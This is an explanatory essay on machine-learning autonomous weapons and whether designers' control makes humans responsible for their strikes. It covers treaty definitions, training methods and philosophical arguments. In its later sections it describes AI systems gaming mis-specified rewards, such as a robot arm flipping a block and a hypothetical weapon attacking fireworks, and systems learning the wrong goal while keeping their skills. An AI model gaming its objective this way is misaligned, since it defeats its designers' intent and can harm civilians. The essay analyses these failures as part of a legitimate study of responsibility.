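# Learning autonomous weapons, designer control and legal responsibility

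## Autonomous weapons, machine learning and the law of armed conflict

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Militaries have had simple ones for generations. A growing number now contain software that engineers trained on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Governments, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the people who build and use these weapons still control them closely enough to be held responsible for the harm they cause.

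### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met in Geneva from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its negotiating draft of 18 December 2025, provisionally defines such a weapon as an integrated system, made up of one or more weapons and other technology, that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Engaging a target means applying force to it.

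The group added that a weapon still fits this description if a human operator has set the parameters of the target in advance. Without that addition the definition would cover very little, because people almost always decide what kind of target a weapon is for before they launch it. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives on radars. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains that people compile a library of the radar signals that hostile air defences emit, and the Harpy searches for a signal that matches an entry, attacks the source, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The Harpy is autonomous because it selects the individual radar, even though people have chosen the type of target.

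The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The wording had changed slightly by then. In an automatic United Nations transcript of a session shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. He also distinguished a category of targets, within which the system finds its own objects to attack, from a specific group that military personnel have selected, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that works from a category still falls within the definition.

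Autonomous weapons do not require machine learning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines and some of the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles as autonomous weapons. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) gives the US Navy's Mark 24 torpedo as an early example. In 1943 it used a microphone to home in on German submarines. In all these weapons, sensor readings trigger the strike, so the user generally does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

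### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a label or a steering command. It has a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. The parameters and the outputs are more or less random at first. Training changes $\theta$ until the outputs are good by a measure that engineers have chosen.

In supervised learning the measure comes from labelled data. People collect examples and attach the right answer to each one: this image shows a tank, that one a tractor. The model takes in an image of a tank and returns a score of, say, 0.6 for "tank". A formula known as the loss measures how far the score lies from the label. An optimisation algorithm then works out which way each parameter would have to move to reduce the loss, and moves all of them slightly:

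$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over the examples, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to the parameters, and $\eta$ is a small step size. After many repetitions the model scores well on the training examples, and engineers check it on examples they held back.

Engineers training a system to recognise tanks choose the examples, the labels and the loss, and the algorithm finds parameters that make the loss small. Nobody specifies what a tank looks like, so those parameters may respond to the shape of a turret, or to the mud that happened to surround most of the tanks in the photographs. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* cautions that supervised learning assumes training data that are comprehensive and representative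 of the place of use. That assumption rarely holds in defence, because operational data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately deceptive. The quantity of data is less of a problem than it was. According to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. However, footage from one war may not represent the next.

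Learning from reward, or reinforcement learning, does without the right answers. Engineers place the model in a situation, usually a simulated one, where it takes actions, and they write a rule that awards points for results. Imagine an interceptor drone in a simulator that gains 1 point for hitting a hostile aircraft, loses 5 for hitting a friendly one and gets nothing for holding back. Its first moves are close to random. Now and then a run ends in a hit on a hostile aircraft, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters so that the moves in that run become more likely. Moves that led to poor totals become less likely. Over a very large number of runs the algorithm pushes $\theta$ towards whatever behaviour raises the expected total,

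$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the runs that the model's behaviour produces. Nobody demonstrates a manoeuvre; engineers write the score, and the search turns up a way of earning it.

Whoever chooses the scores also decides, perhaps without noticing, how likely a target must be to be hostile before the drone should attack. If the aircraft ahead is hostile with probability $p$, an attack in this example earns $p - 5(1-p)$ points on average, which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds 5/6. With the numbers 1 and 5, the drone should therefore attack once that probability passes about 83 per cent.

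### Frozen models and in-use learning

In both methods, learning is the change in $\theta$. Engineers can stop this change before the weapon is fielded, which leaves a frozen model, or let it continue afterwards, which is called in-use learning. With in-use learning, what happens to the weapon in service changes how it later behaves.

Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, is a military example of a frozen model, at least as Sari describes it in his Lieber Institute article. Its target-recognition software learns the characteristics of target types before a strike. In flight, it compares its camera images with those learned representations without learning anything further.

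There is no well-documented example of a weapon that learns while in use, so the example here is hypothetical. A gun turret protects a post by shooting down drones, and after every engagement it updates its recognition model, adding any aircraft that went on to attack the post to its examples of hostile aircraft. Two turrets that were identical when they left the factory could react differently to the same quadcopter after a month at different posts, and neither would still be running the model that the testers approved.

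Much military practice lies between these two cases. The Australian Army Research Centre holds that AI-enabled systems need regular updates to stay effective. When engineers retrain a model on new footage, test it and load it onto the drones, the weapon no longer behaves as it did when it entered service. But the engineers make the change in a workshop, someone approves it, and the model the troops receive stays fixed until the next update.

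Freezing the parameters does not keep performance steady either. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists drift after deployment, a decline in performance over time, among the problems of military AI. A frozen model's performance can decline because the battlefield changes while the model does not. For example, if an enemy welds cages onto its tanks, the model's inputs change, and the old parameters may no longer suit them.

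### Learning in the weapons of today

Militaries already use weapons with learned components in combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 AI-enabled military systems from public data of 2019 to 2024 and mark 14 of them as deployed. Their table includes both weapons and software that advises human planners. The deployed weapons include the Turkish Kargu and the Russian Lancet, both loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area and then crash into a target). The Lancet reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting, and Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine. The law professor Nehal Bhuta told Fleming that the drones Ukraine sent against targets deep inside Russia in June 2025 used machine learning to select, identify and strike them, based on preprogrammed instructions. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both armies were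 using AI-powered drones by October 2026.

It is harder to establish how often such drones attack without human intervention. The most striking claim concerns a mid-2024 test near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an account in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which credits the story to *New Scientist*, reports that the drones killed two Russian soldiers and calls the mission a one-off. The claim originated with a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially maintains that it fields no such weapons.

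The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had been more sceptical, concluding that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the AI was not good enough. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* uses a demanding definition of autonomy, the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. Ten drones with orders to destroy whatever they found could fall short of that standard and still be autonomous weapons in the Geneva sense.

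According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and human operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits loosening as militaries widen the range of targets and build AI into targeting.

No fielded weapon is publicly known to learn in use, though the evidence for this is indirect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to an influential definition of autonomous weapons that requires a system to expand its own capabilities beyond human expectations with no human involved. They argue that it would exclude most systems that are deployed or nearly so, which suggests that most weapons in service do not learn this way. Militaries rarely publish how they update their models, so a secret exception is possible, but it would face legal objections.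 The ICRC argues that a weapon would likely be unlawful in itself if machine learning could change its functioning after an attack has begun, in ways its user did not foresee. The Geneva draft also contains a proposed limit on real-time learning. Most current disputes about responsibility therefore concern models that do not change during use, while weapons that learn in use are a harder case that may arise later.

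### The rules for attacks, and whom they bind

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians or at soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attackers expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to take feasible steps to reduce the danger to civilians. A separate rule prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their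 effects as the law requires.

All of these rules require judgements about particular targets, but an autonomous weapon finds its particular target only after a human has activated it. Lawyers disagree about how to deal with this. The ICRC holds that humans must make these judgements before activation, so a commander has to be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. It therefore calls for tight limits on targets, area and duration. Sari replies in his Lieber Institute article that verification applies to the specific object under attack. A commander can determine beforehand that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but not that an object detected by a sensor an hour later will be a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. That part of the check has to happen after launch, and if no human is involved by then,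 the machine must perform it.

Sari has the stronger argument on timing, since nobody can identify an object before it appears. But his conclusion gives the weapon only a task, not a duty. He and the ICRC agree on this, as did the states in Geneva. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, the law's obligations fall on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This rules out blaming the weapon but leaves open whether any person was at fault for a given strike.

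### Four kinds of responsibility and the control argument

Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier and destroys it. Responsibility for the deaths could take any of four forms:

- Moral responsibility: somebody deserves blame for the deaths, whatever a court decides.
- Criminal responsibility: a court can convict a person of a crime, which normally requires a mental element (*mens rea*) such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.
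- State responsibility: a state has breached international law through conduct that counts as its own, and owes reparation.
- Civil liability: the victims' families can obtain compensation from a defendant such as the manufacturer.

The control argument offers a common basis for all four. The argument is that even if a weapon learns, it stays within limits set by its designers (the people who specify, program, train and test it), so humans control the weapon and are responsible for what it does.

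If the control argument is sound, some designer, commander or operator failed when the bus was destroyed, and investigators face the familiar problem of finding evidence of who it was. If it is unsound, some strikes may do wrongful harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Courts could then leave the families without a culprit, or convict an officer or engineer for something that person neither intended nor could have foreseen. The answer also affects what states should demand before they field such weapons, because a government that trusts the control argument has less reason to restrict learning.

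## The argument that a learning weapon stays within its designers' intent

The control argument is older than any learning weapon. In a 1960 dispute in *Science* over a program that played checkers, two scientists set out the argument's main claims and the main doubt about them.

### A checkers program and its author

The program was the work of Arthur Samuel at IBM. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), reported that a computer needed only eight or ten hours of play to learn a better game than its programmer could play. On each turn the program worked through possible moves and replies several steps ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then chose the move with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent would always make the most damaging reply. The score was a weighted sum:

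$$S = w_0 P + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

$P$ is the program's advantage in pieces, and each $f_i$ measures some other feature of the position that Samuel thought might matter. He did not know how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it was good or bad for the player, so he had the program learn $w_1$ to $w_n$ from experience. He fixed the sign of $w_0$ himself. He noted that if the sign were reversed, the program would play to give its pieces away, and learning could only make it better at doing so. He considered the sign one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

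The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew a more worrying conclusion from such programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He wanted to refute a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener conceded that a checkers program could consider only a rigid list of factors, but its tactics and the weights it settled on for them could be quite unforeseen. Since the program also beat the man who wrote it, Wiener concluded that it had escaped that man's "completely effective control".

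That is a modest claim, and Wiener based it as much on time as on originality. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but they may do so long after it has finished its task. He compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch cannot control the machine without the information that would show when to use it.

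Wiener thought it quite likely that militaries would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a push-button war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice everything else, including national survival, to win on points.

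Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he denied that machines have a will and defended the belief that Wiener had attacked, allowing only for the occasional malfunction. He wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. Anyone who disagreed, he argued, had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

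The two men could both be right, because they were largely answering different questions. Samuel explained where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener asked whether anybody could foresee the results and stop them in time. Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc*, which discusses Samuel's program by name, gives an example. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God plays a game against the Devil, his own creation. The Devil seems to owe all his powers to God, yet God may lose unless he is strictly omnipotent, just as Samuel had already lost to his own program.

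Samuel did not think this defeat supported Wiener's case. In the *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reported Samuel's explanation that the program won through perfect memory, accuracy and speed, and did in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel expected later programs to rewrite their own rules, and even the way they rewrote them, but only once people had shown them how. He admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people, but thought it about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Even with such a machine, he expected people's control to grow as they understood it better.

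The exception matters more now than in 1964. In his checkers paper, Samuel distinguished his own method from what he called the neural-net approach, in which reward and punishment shape a randomly connected network. The learned models in today's weapons also start out more or less random, and they are much closer to the neural-net approach than to his. They are a problem for his position even if they are far less complex than a brain, because he tied control to understanding, and engineers can now train a model to recognise tanks without knowing whether it responds to turrets or to mud.

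Samuel never changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier Wiener paper and called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. But a machine can do a lot of good even if no one can foresee or stop what it does next.

### Acting autonomously without having autonomy

Ross Bellaby makes a more careful version of Samuel's claim that machines have no will of their own. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021), he distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A machine acts autonomously when it makes decisions without oversight, within a framework that somebody else has set. To have autonomy, it would have to govern itself, which means being able to examine every assumption its makers gave it, including its values and ways of reasoning, and rewrite any it rejected.

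Soldiers also work within limits, carrying out the missions they receive. Bellaby replies to this objection that a soldier can always refuse an order, and should refuse an unjustified one, because military training is not built into a person the way code is built into a machine.

Bellaby argues that learning does not give a weapon this capacity. Programmers use learning because they cannot write a rule for every situation in a war. Instead, they supply examples and basic principles, and the machine extrapolates from them. It may reach answers nobody had considered, but Bellaby still regards this as a complex kind of automation because the weapon remains bound by its programming. He concludes that it is not a full moral agent and that people are responsible for its killings.

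To decide who is responsible, he asks whether a person owed a duty of care, what that person knew or should have known, and how far that person's conduct caused the harm. By these criteria, a diligent programmer has a low degree of responsibility, but always some. The soldier who presses the launch button has hardly any, because refusing would make little difference. Commanders and senior policymakers have the most, because they decide whether to have such weapons and where to send them. No one's responsibility is reduced because others are also responsible.

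Bellaby's account so far is consistent with the control argument, but he also holds that extrapolation is only ever a best guess, and that it becomes less dependable the further a situation lies from the examples. Officers and politicians therefore have to answer for decisions that they cannot directly control or reasonably expect to predict. They would deserve punishment for unjustified deaths as if they had caused them personally. Bellaby counts this against the weapons. He does not think machines with real autonomy would solve the problem, because a weapon that can reject its makers' assumptions can also turn on its owners.

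Bellaby reasons that because the machine cannot bear moral responsibility for a killing, a human must. That follows only if somebody has to be responsible for every wrongful death, which philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps deny. His own test of knowledge weakens the argument further. If nobody could reasonably have predicted a strike, that would normally count in a person's favour, and Bellaby accepts this for programmers. He holds commanders to a stricter duty to inform themselves about the effects of their decisions, but this duty is of little use when the information does not exist.

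### Bounded autonomy

Bellaby and Jan Maarten Schraagen, a human-factors researcher, agree that people set the limits within which a weapon operates, and Schraagen finds this reassuring. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), he borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is bounded because people reason sensibly, but only about a simplified model of the world. Schraagen thinks machine autonomy is bounded in the same way. By the standard he adopts, a fully autonomous system would have to keep functioning in its environment, act without help, and set its own goals and strategy, and no existing weapon does all three.

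He then separates platform autonomy from mission autonomy. Platform autonomy is the weapon's ability to select and engage targets on its own. Mission autonomy belongs to humans, who decide what the weapon is for and under which constraints it works. Often hundreds of people take part, from those who design and test the weapon to those who plan its targets. Schraagen sees no reason to supervise the Harpy in flight unless someone distrusts its testing or the target criteria people gave it. He thinks that looking only at what happens after activation is like blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way the hospital is organised.

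Schraagen also reports an objection from the philosopher Linda Eggert that human control before activation does not amount to human control afterwards. People may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the weapon later selects which individuals to attack, and the reason for its choice may not be clear. Schraagen answers that a weapon whose choices depart from its constraints has not been properly tested, and that commanders would not trust it. In Schraagen's view, they should not use a weapon that starts to set its own goals or do things nobody programmed it to do.

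This is sound advice to a commander, but it does not answer Eggert's question, which is whether humans control the weapon once it is running. He replies that they should not field a weapon they cannot control. His reply also relies on tests to reveal the problem beforehand, but later in the same chapter he warns that test conditions may not represent the conditions of use, that surprise is "continuous and ever-present", and that commanders outside completely routine situations will have to decide with incomplete knowledge.

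Schraagen defends only frozen models that have passed good tests. He does not defend weapons that keep learning in use, such as a gun turret that retrains itself after every engagement. He thinks a weapon that could change its own rules without anyone intervening would be under no human control at all, and he expects commanders to reject it as unpredictable.

### The premises

Samuel, Bellaby and Schraagen each supply parts of the control argument, though none of them sets out the whole. Step by step, it runs as follows:

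1. Learning only adjusts a weapon's behaviour inside a structure that people chose.
2. So all of the weapon's behaviour derives from human intentions.
3. Whoever sets the bounds controls what happens inside them.
4. Such control suffices for responsibility.

If all of this is true, humans are responsible for whatever a learning weapon does.

The claim about structure has the most support. Samuel's program considered only legal moves, and practice could not stop it from counting pieces as valuable. In a modern weapon, engineers choose the model's inputs, its possible outputs, the loss function and the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. A model that outputs only labels will never begin to steer the aircraft. The claim holds even for a weapon that learns during use, because people write the rule by which it updates itself.

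However, a model's structure can allow so many behaviours that staying within it guarantees very little. If a model marks each image either "attack" or "hold", there are $2^{100}$ ways to mark 100 different images, which is more than $10^{30}$. A flexible enough model can produce any of them with the right parameters. One of them marks every bus "attack" and every tank "hold", and it lies within the structure the engineers chose, just as the correct one does. Training determines which one the model produces, and when a weapon learns in use, the enemy supplies some of the training examples.

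The best support for the second premise, that all behaviour derives from human intentions, is still Samuel's challenge: if a machine has no will, where else could its behaviour come from? One answer is that it comes partly from the world. The model learned about mud because there was mud in the photographs, though nobody meant to teach it that. Samuel did not know the right weights for his checkers program, but the program could work them out from play because the rules of checkers make some positions better than others. Human intentions are therefore among the causes of everything a learning weapon does, but they are not the only cause. On that reading the premise is true, but much weaker than the claim that people intended what the weapon did.

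### From "derived" to "intended"

The interceptor drone described earlier, with its 1 point for a hostile aircraft and its penalty of 5 for a friendly one, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose its engineers picked the 5 because losing a friendly aircraft felt about five times as bad as shooting down a hostile one was good. They never worked out the resulting threshold of 5/6, and if someone had asked, they would have wanted the drone to be 99 per cent sure. With a penalty of $c$ points the threshold is

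$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

so they needed a penalty of 99. The drone that attacks at 85 per cent does so because of what its engineers specified, and the derivation takes one line of algebra. They did not intend it to attack at 85 per cent.

Someone can intend a rule without intending everything that follows from it. Wiener made the same point with a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. So the claim that designers intend whatever a weapon derives from their rules needs its own defence.

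A defender can appeal to delegation: Samuel wanted his program to win and left the moves to it, so even its surprising moves can reasonably be called his "subsidiary intentions". This argument holds only while the behaviour serves the designers' purpose, so it fails when a weapon destroys a bus full of civilians, which serves no purpose its designers had.

The model that mistook the bus for a troop carrier may have carried out every calculation as it was trained to, so even Samuel's exception for malfunctions, which looks more promising, may not cover the strike. If defenders call the strike a malfunction merely because nobody wanted the result, then "machines do only what people intend, barring malfunction" becomes true by definition and cannot help settle who is responsible for the strike. If they do not call it a malfunction, they have to say that the designers intended it, which is false.

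The remaining option is to argue that the designers foresaw errors of this kind, or should have. That may well be enough to blame them, but it replaces intent with foresight. A reader has to separate the various meanings of "within intent" to tell which of them a learning weapon satisfies.

### From bounds to responsibility

The third premise, that whoever sets the bounds controls what happens inside them, has a good deal of truth. A weapon that homes only on listed radar signals will not attack a building that emits none, and a munition that runs out of fuel after an hour will not kill anyone the next day. How much control this gives depends on what the bounds leave open. If they allow several possible targets, whoever set them has not decided which one the weapon will attack.

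A further problem, and perhaps the most serious one for the premise, is that one of the limits on the weapon depends on the learned model itself. A commander who sends a weapon against troop carriers limits it to an area, a period and a type of target. Ordinary navigation software and a timer can enforce the first two, but only the learned model on board can tell a troop carrier from a bus. If it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the weapon breaks the limit that matters most to the passengers while staying within the set area and period. The Harpy is a misleading example here because people wrote its list of signals by hand.

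The fourth premise is that this sort of control suffices for responsibility, and its support comes mostly from the way armies already work. Bellaby points out that commanding officers do not control their soldiers' every move, yet they are responsible for deploying them, for their training and for the clarity of their orders. A defender of the argument can say the same about weapons. However, when a properly trained and briefed soldier commits a murder that nobody could have foreseen, the soldier usually takes the blame, not the officer. A machine cannot take that blame, and philosophers disagree about whether it should then pass to the officer. The answer may vary with the kind of responsibility. For example, a manufacturer's control over a weapon might be enough for a bereaved family to win compensation, but would never be enough for a murder conviction.

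## Intended, specified, foreseen: what "within intent" can mean

Saying that a weapon stays "within intent" can mean that it stays within any of five sets of behaviour. A behaviour here is one action in one situation, such as attacking a particular vehicle at a particular moment, so a manoeuvre that is welcome against a rocket launcher can be disastrous against a bus.

### Five sets of behaviour

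- $H$ contains everything the hardware permits. A drone with fuel for one hour cannot hit anything two hours away.
- $L$ contains everything the hard limits permit. Something outside the learned model enforces these limits, for example navigation software that keeps the drone inside an area.
- $S$ contains everything the specification rewards, meaning whatever would score well under the objective, training data and rules that designers actually gave the system.
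- $F$ contains everything the designers foresaw.
- $W$ contains everything the designers wanted.

Hard limits can only take options away, so $L \subseteq H$. The gap between the two can be large. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission unaided, but an operator reportedly has to approve each attack. Software that blocks each attack until the operator approves it is a hard limit. If only a standing order requires approval, unapproved attacks are still in $L$, because only discipline prevents them.

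The outcomes designers want ($W$) only partly overlap with the outcomes they foresee ($F$). *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo, which surprised human experts with a pivotal move against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its designers wanted it to win, so the move was in $W$ even if none of them foresaw it. A false alarm that engineers expect but do not want is in $F$ but not in $W$.

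A weapon can also stay inside $H$, $L$ and $S$ and still do something its designers did not want. The interceptor drone described earlier does so when it attacks an aircraft that is 85 per cent likely to be hostile, although its engineers wanted it to be 99 per cent sure. Its scoring rule rewards the attack, the hardware allows it, and so do the hard limits if the aircraft is inside the permitted area. Calling this attack $b$,

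$$b \in H \cap L \cap S, \qquad b \notin W$$

Armies have a looser notion of intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, in which a commander sets out the purpose, method and end state of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out the rest with "disciplined initiative". A lieutenant who takes an unexpected route is still acting within the commander's intent if the route serves the purpose. By this standard, unexpected behaviour is not in itself an objection to a weapon, though destroying a bus full of civilians still would be. The commander's intent may also differ from the designers'. Designers may want a drone to hit every launcher it finds, while the commander wants to spare one parked beside a hospital.

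### The arrow that corrects its own flight

Conforming to someone's intent is different from being under their control. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines an arrow with stabilisers that steer it back to the trajectory a human programmed. In her view, no human controls the arrow in flight, yet it conforms to human intent.

The reverse can happen too. Devitt's expert archer has meaningful control because she senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but someone may still step in front of the target after she lets go. A novice who shoots rashly lacks that control but may still hit the bullseye. Devitt observes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted harm from such late changes as terrible but not immoral if the shooter did their best with what they knew. If that is right, controlling a shot does not make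 someone blameworthy for everything it hits.

Defenders of the control argument could reply that the archer controls the arrow through its stabilisers, much as a driver controls a car through power steering. This is a fair description because the archer has already set the trajectory to which the stabilisers return the arrow. Devitt compares the arrow to Tomahawk cruise missiles and loitering munitions that keep to a target a human has selected.

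The comparison to an arrow with stabilisers poorly describes a weapon that receives only a category of target. An arrow that had to learn from photographs what a bullseye looks like might mistake a dinner plate for one, and its stabilisers would carry it there just as accurately. Accurate steering helps only if the right object is selected, and in such a weapon the learned model makes that selection.

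### Rewarding the wrong thing

A weapon can depart from its designers' intent if its objective is mis-specified, meaning that it rewards the wrong thing. Krakovna and her colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the red block upside down instead. They blame the specification and not the learning algorithm, which had found a good way to earn the reward.

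Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain that such mistakes are hard to avoid because designers usually have to write a simplified proxy for an aim that is too complicated to express mathematically. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the proxy the designers write) and the revealed specification (what the system turns out to do). A mis-specified objective is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, or between $W$ and $S$.

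Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give a hypothetical military example of a weapon that is meant to reduce the enemy's presence by minimising the sound of gunfire, and starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. Tests would probably expose such a crude mistake. Rudner and Toner expect engineers to catch the simplest errors before deployment and worry more about subtle ones that tests do not reveal. Better learning algorithms may not help with those because, as Krakovna and her colleagues point out, a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a weaker one would have missed.

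### Learning the wrong rule

A weapon can also act outside its designers' intent even when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that receive only correct feedback in training and still learn the wrong rule. The rule matches the specification in every training situation but departs from it in new ones.

This is possible because training data usually fit more than one rule. Two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, may both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the kinds of solution the model tends towards and on chance, including the random numbers it started from. The designers may not know that the other setting exists.

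Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for systems that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal. A drone that flies expertly through fog to the wrong vehicle fits the term, but one that loses its way in the fog does not, because it has lost an ability. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that the first kind of failure may be more dangerous. The same paper compares the problem to image classifiers that rely on unreliable features. The tank detector that learned to look for mud would be one of these.

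Learning the wrong rule takes a weapon outside $S$ as well as $W$. If a drone attacks an aid lorry for this reason, its specified objective would penalise the attack, just as it would have in training. Bellaby's claim that a learning weapon remains bound by its programming is therefore true only in the weak sense that the program is still running.

The line between a mis-specified objective and a wrongly learned rule is not always clear. Krakovna and her colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so for them unrepresentative data are also a specification error. The difference still matters for blame, because anyone can read a bad scoring rule before the weapon leaves the factory, but only someone who knows where the weapon will be used can see a gap in the data. That person may be the commander rather than the designer.

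### A drone that hunts rocket launchers

A worked example shows how far the hard limits and the designers' wishes can come apart. A drone may attack rocket launchers inside a fixed area for one hour. Navigation software enforces the area and a timer enforces the hour. The area holds 200 vehicles, and 4 of them are launchers. In tests on open farmland, the drone's frozen model detected 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of other vehicles. The drone attacks whatever it flags, with enough munitions to do so. On average it will produce

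$$0.95 \times 4 = 3.8 \ \text{true alarms} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.02 \times 196 \approx 3.9 \ \text{false alarms}$$

About half of the weapon's attacks will hit the wrong vehicle, even though the model classifies nearly 98 per cent of all vehicles correctly, because only 4 of the 200 vehicles are launchers. If half of them were launchers, the same model would give 95 true alarms and 2 false ones. With 4 launchers, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.2 per cent before nine attacks in ten hit a launcher.

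The commander then sends the drone to a forest with the same mix of vehicles. Many of them are timber lorries, whose folded cranes look like launch tubes, and the false-alarm rate rises to 10 per cent.

| Expected result | Farmland | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 3.9 | 19.6 |
| Share of attacks that hit a launcher | 49% | 16% |
| Vehicles classified correctly | 98% | 90% |
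| Hard limits broken | none | none |

A mis-specified objective could explain some of the farmland errors. If the designers trained the model to classify as many vehicles correctly as possible, they gave a missed launcher and a destroyed tractor the same weight. A model that never flagged anything would classify 196 of the 200 vehicles correctly, or 98.0 per cent, slightly more than this model's 97.9 per cent.

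The additional errors in the forest occur because the algorithm learned the wrong rule. On farmland, "long vehicle with something angled on its back" describes almost the same vehicles as "launcher", so the training examples did little to distinguish the two rules.

### Which errors anyone intended or foresaw

Nobody intended any of the false alarms. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts a weapon's harm to people as an accident if nobody meant to harm them, or if nobody intended the harm to happen at that time or place.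 A strike that kills a tractor driver meets both definitions, even if it happens inside the area and within the hour.

The designers did foresee errors like those on the farmland, because they had measured the 2 per cent. If the model's chance of error is independent for each vehicle, the probability that the drone flags none of the 196 is

$$0.98^{196} \approx 0.02$$

Anyone who knew both numbers could therefore be 98 per cent sure of at least one wrong attack, without knowing which vehicle it would hit. But the designers know the error rate, and perhaps only the commander knows how few launchers there are. Unless they share this information, neither can work out that half the attacks will go wrong.

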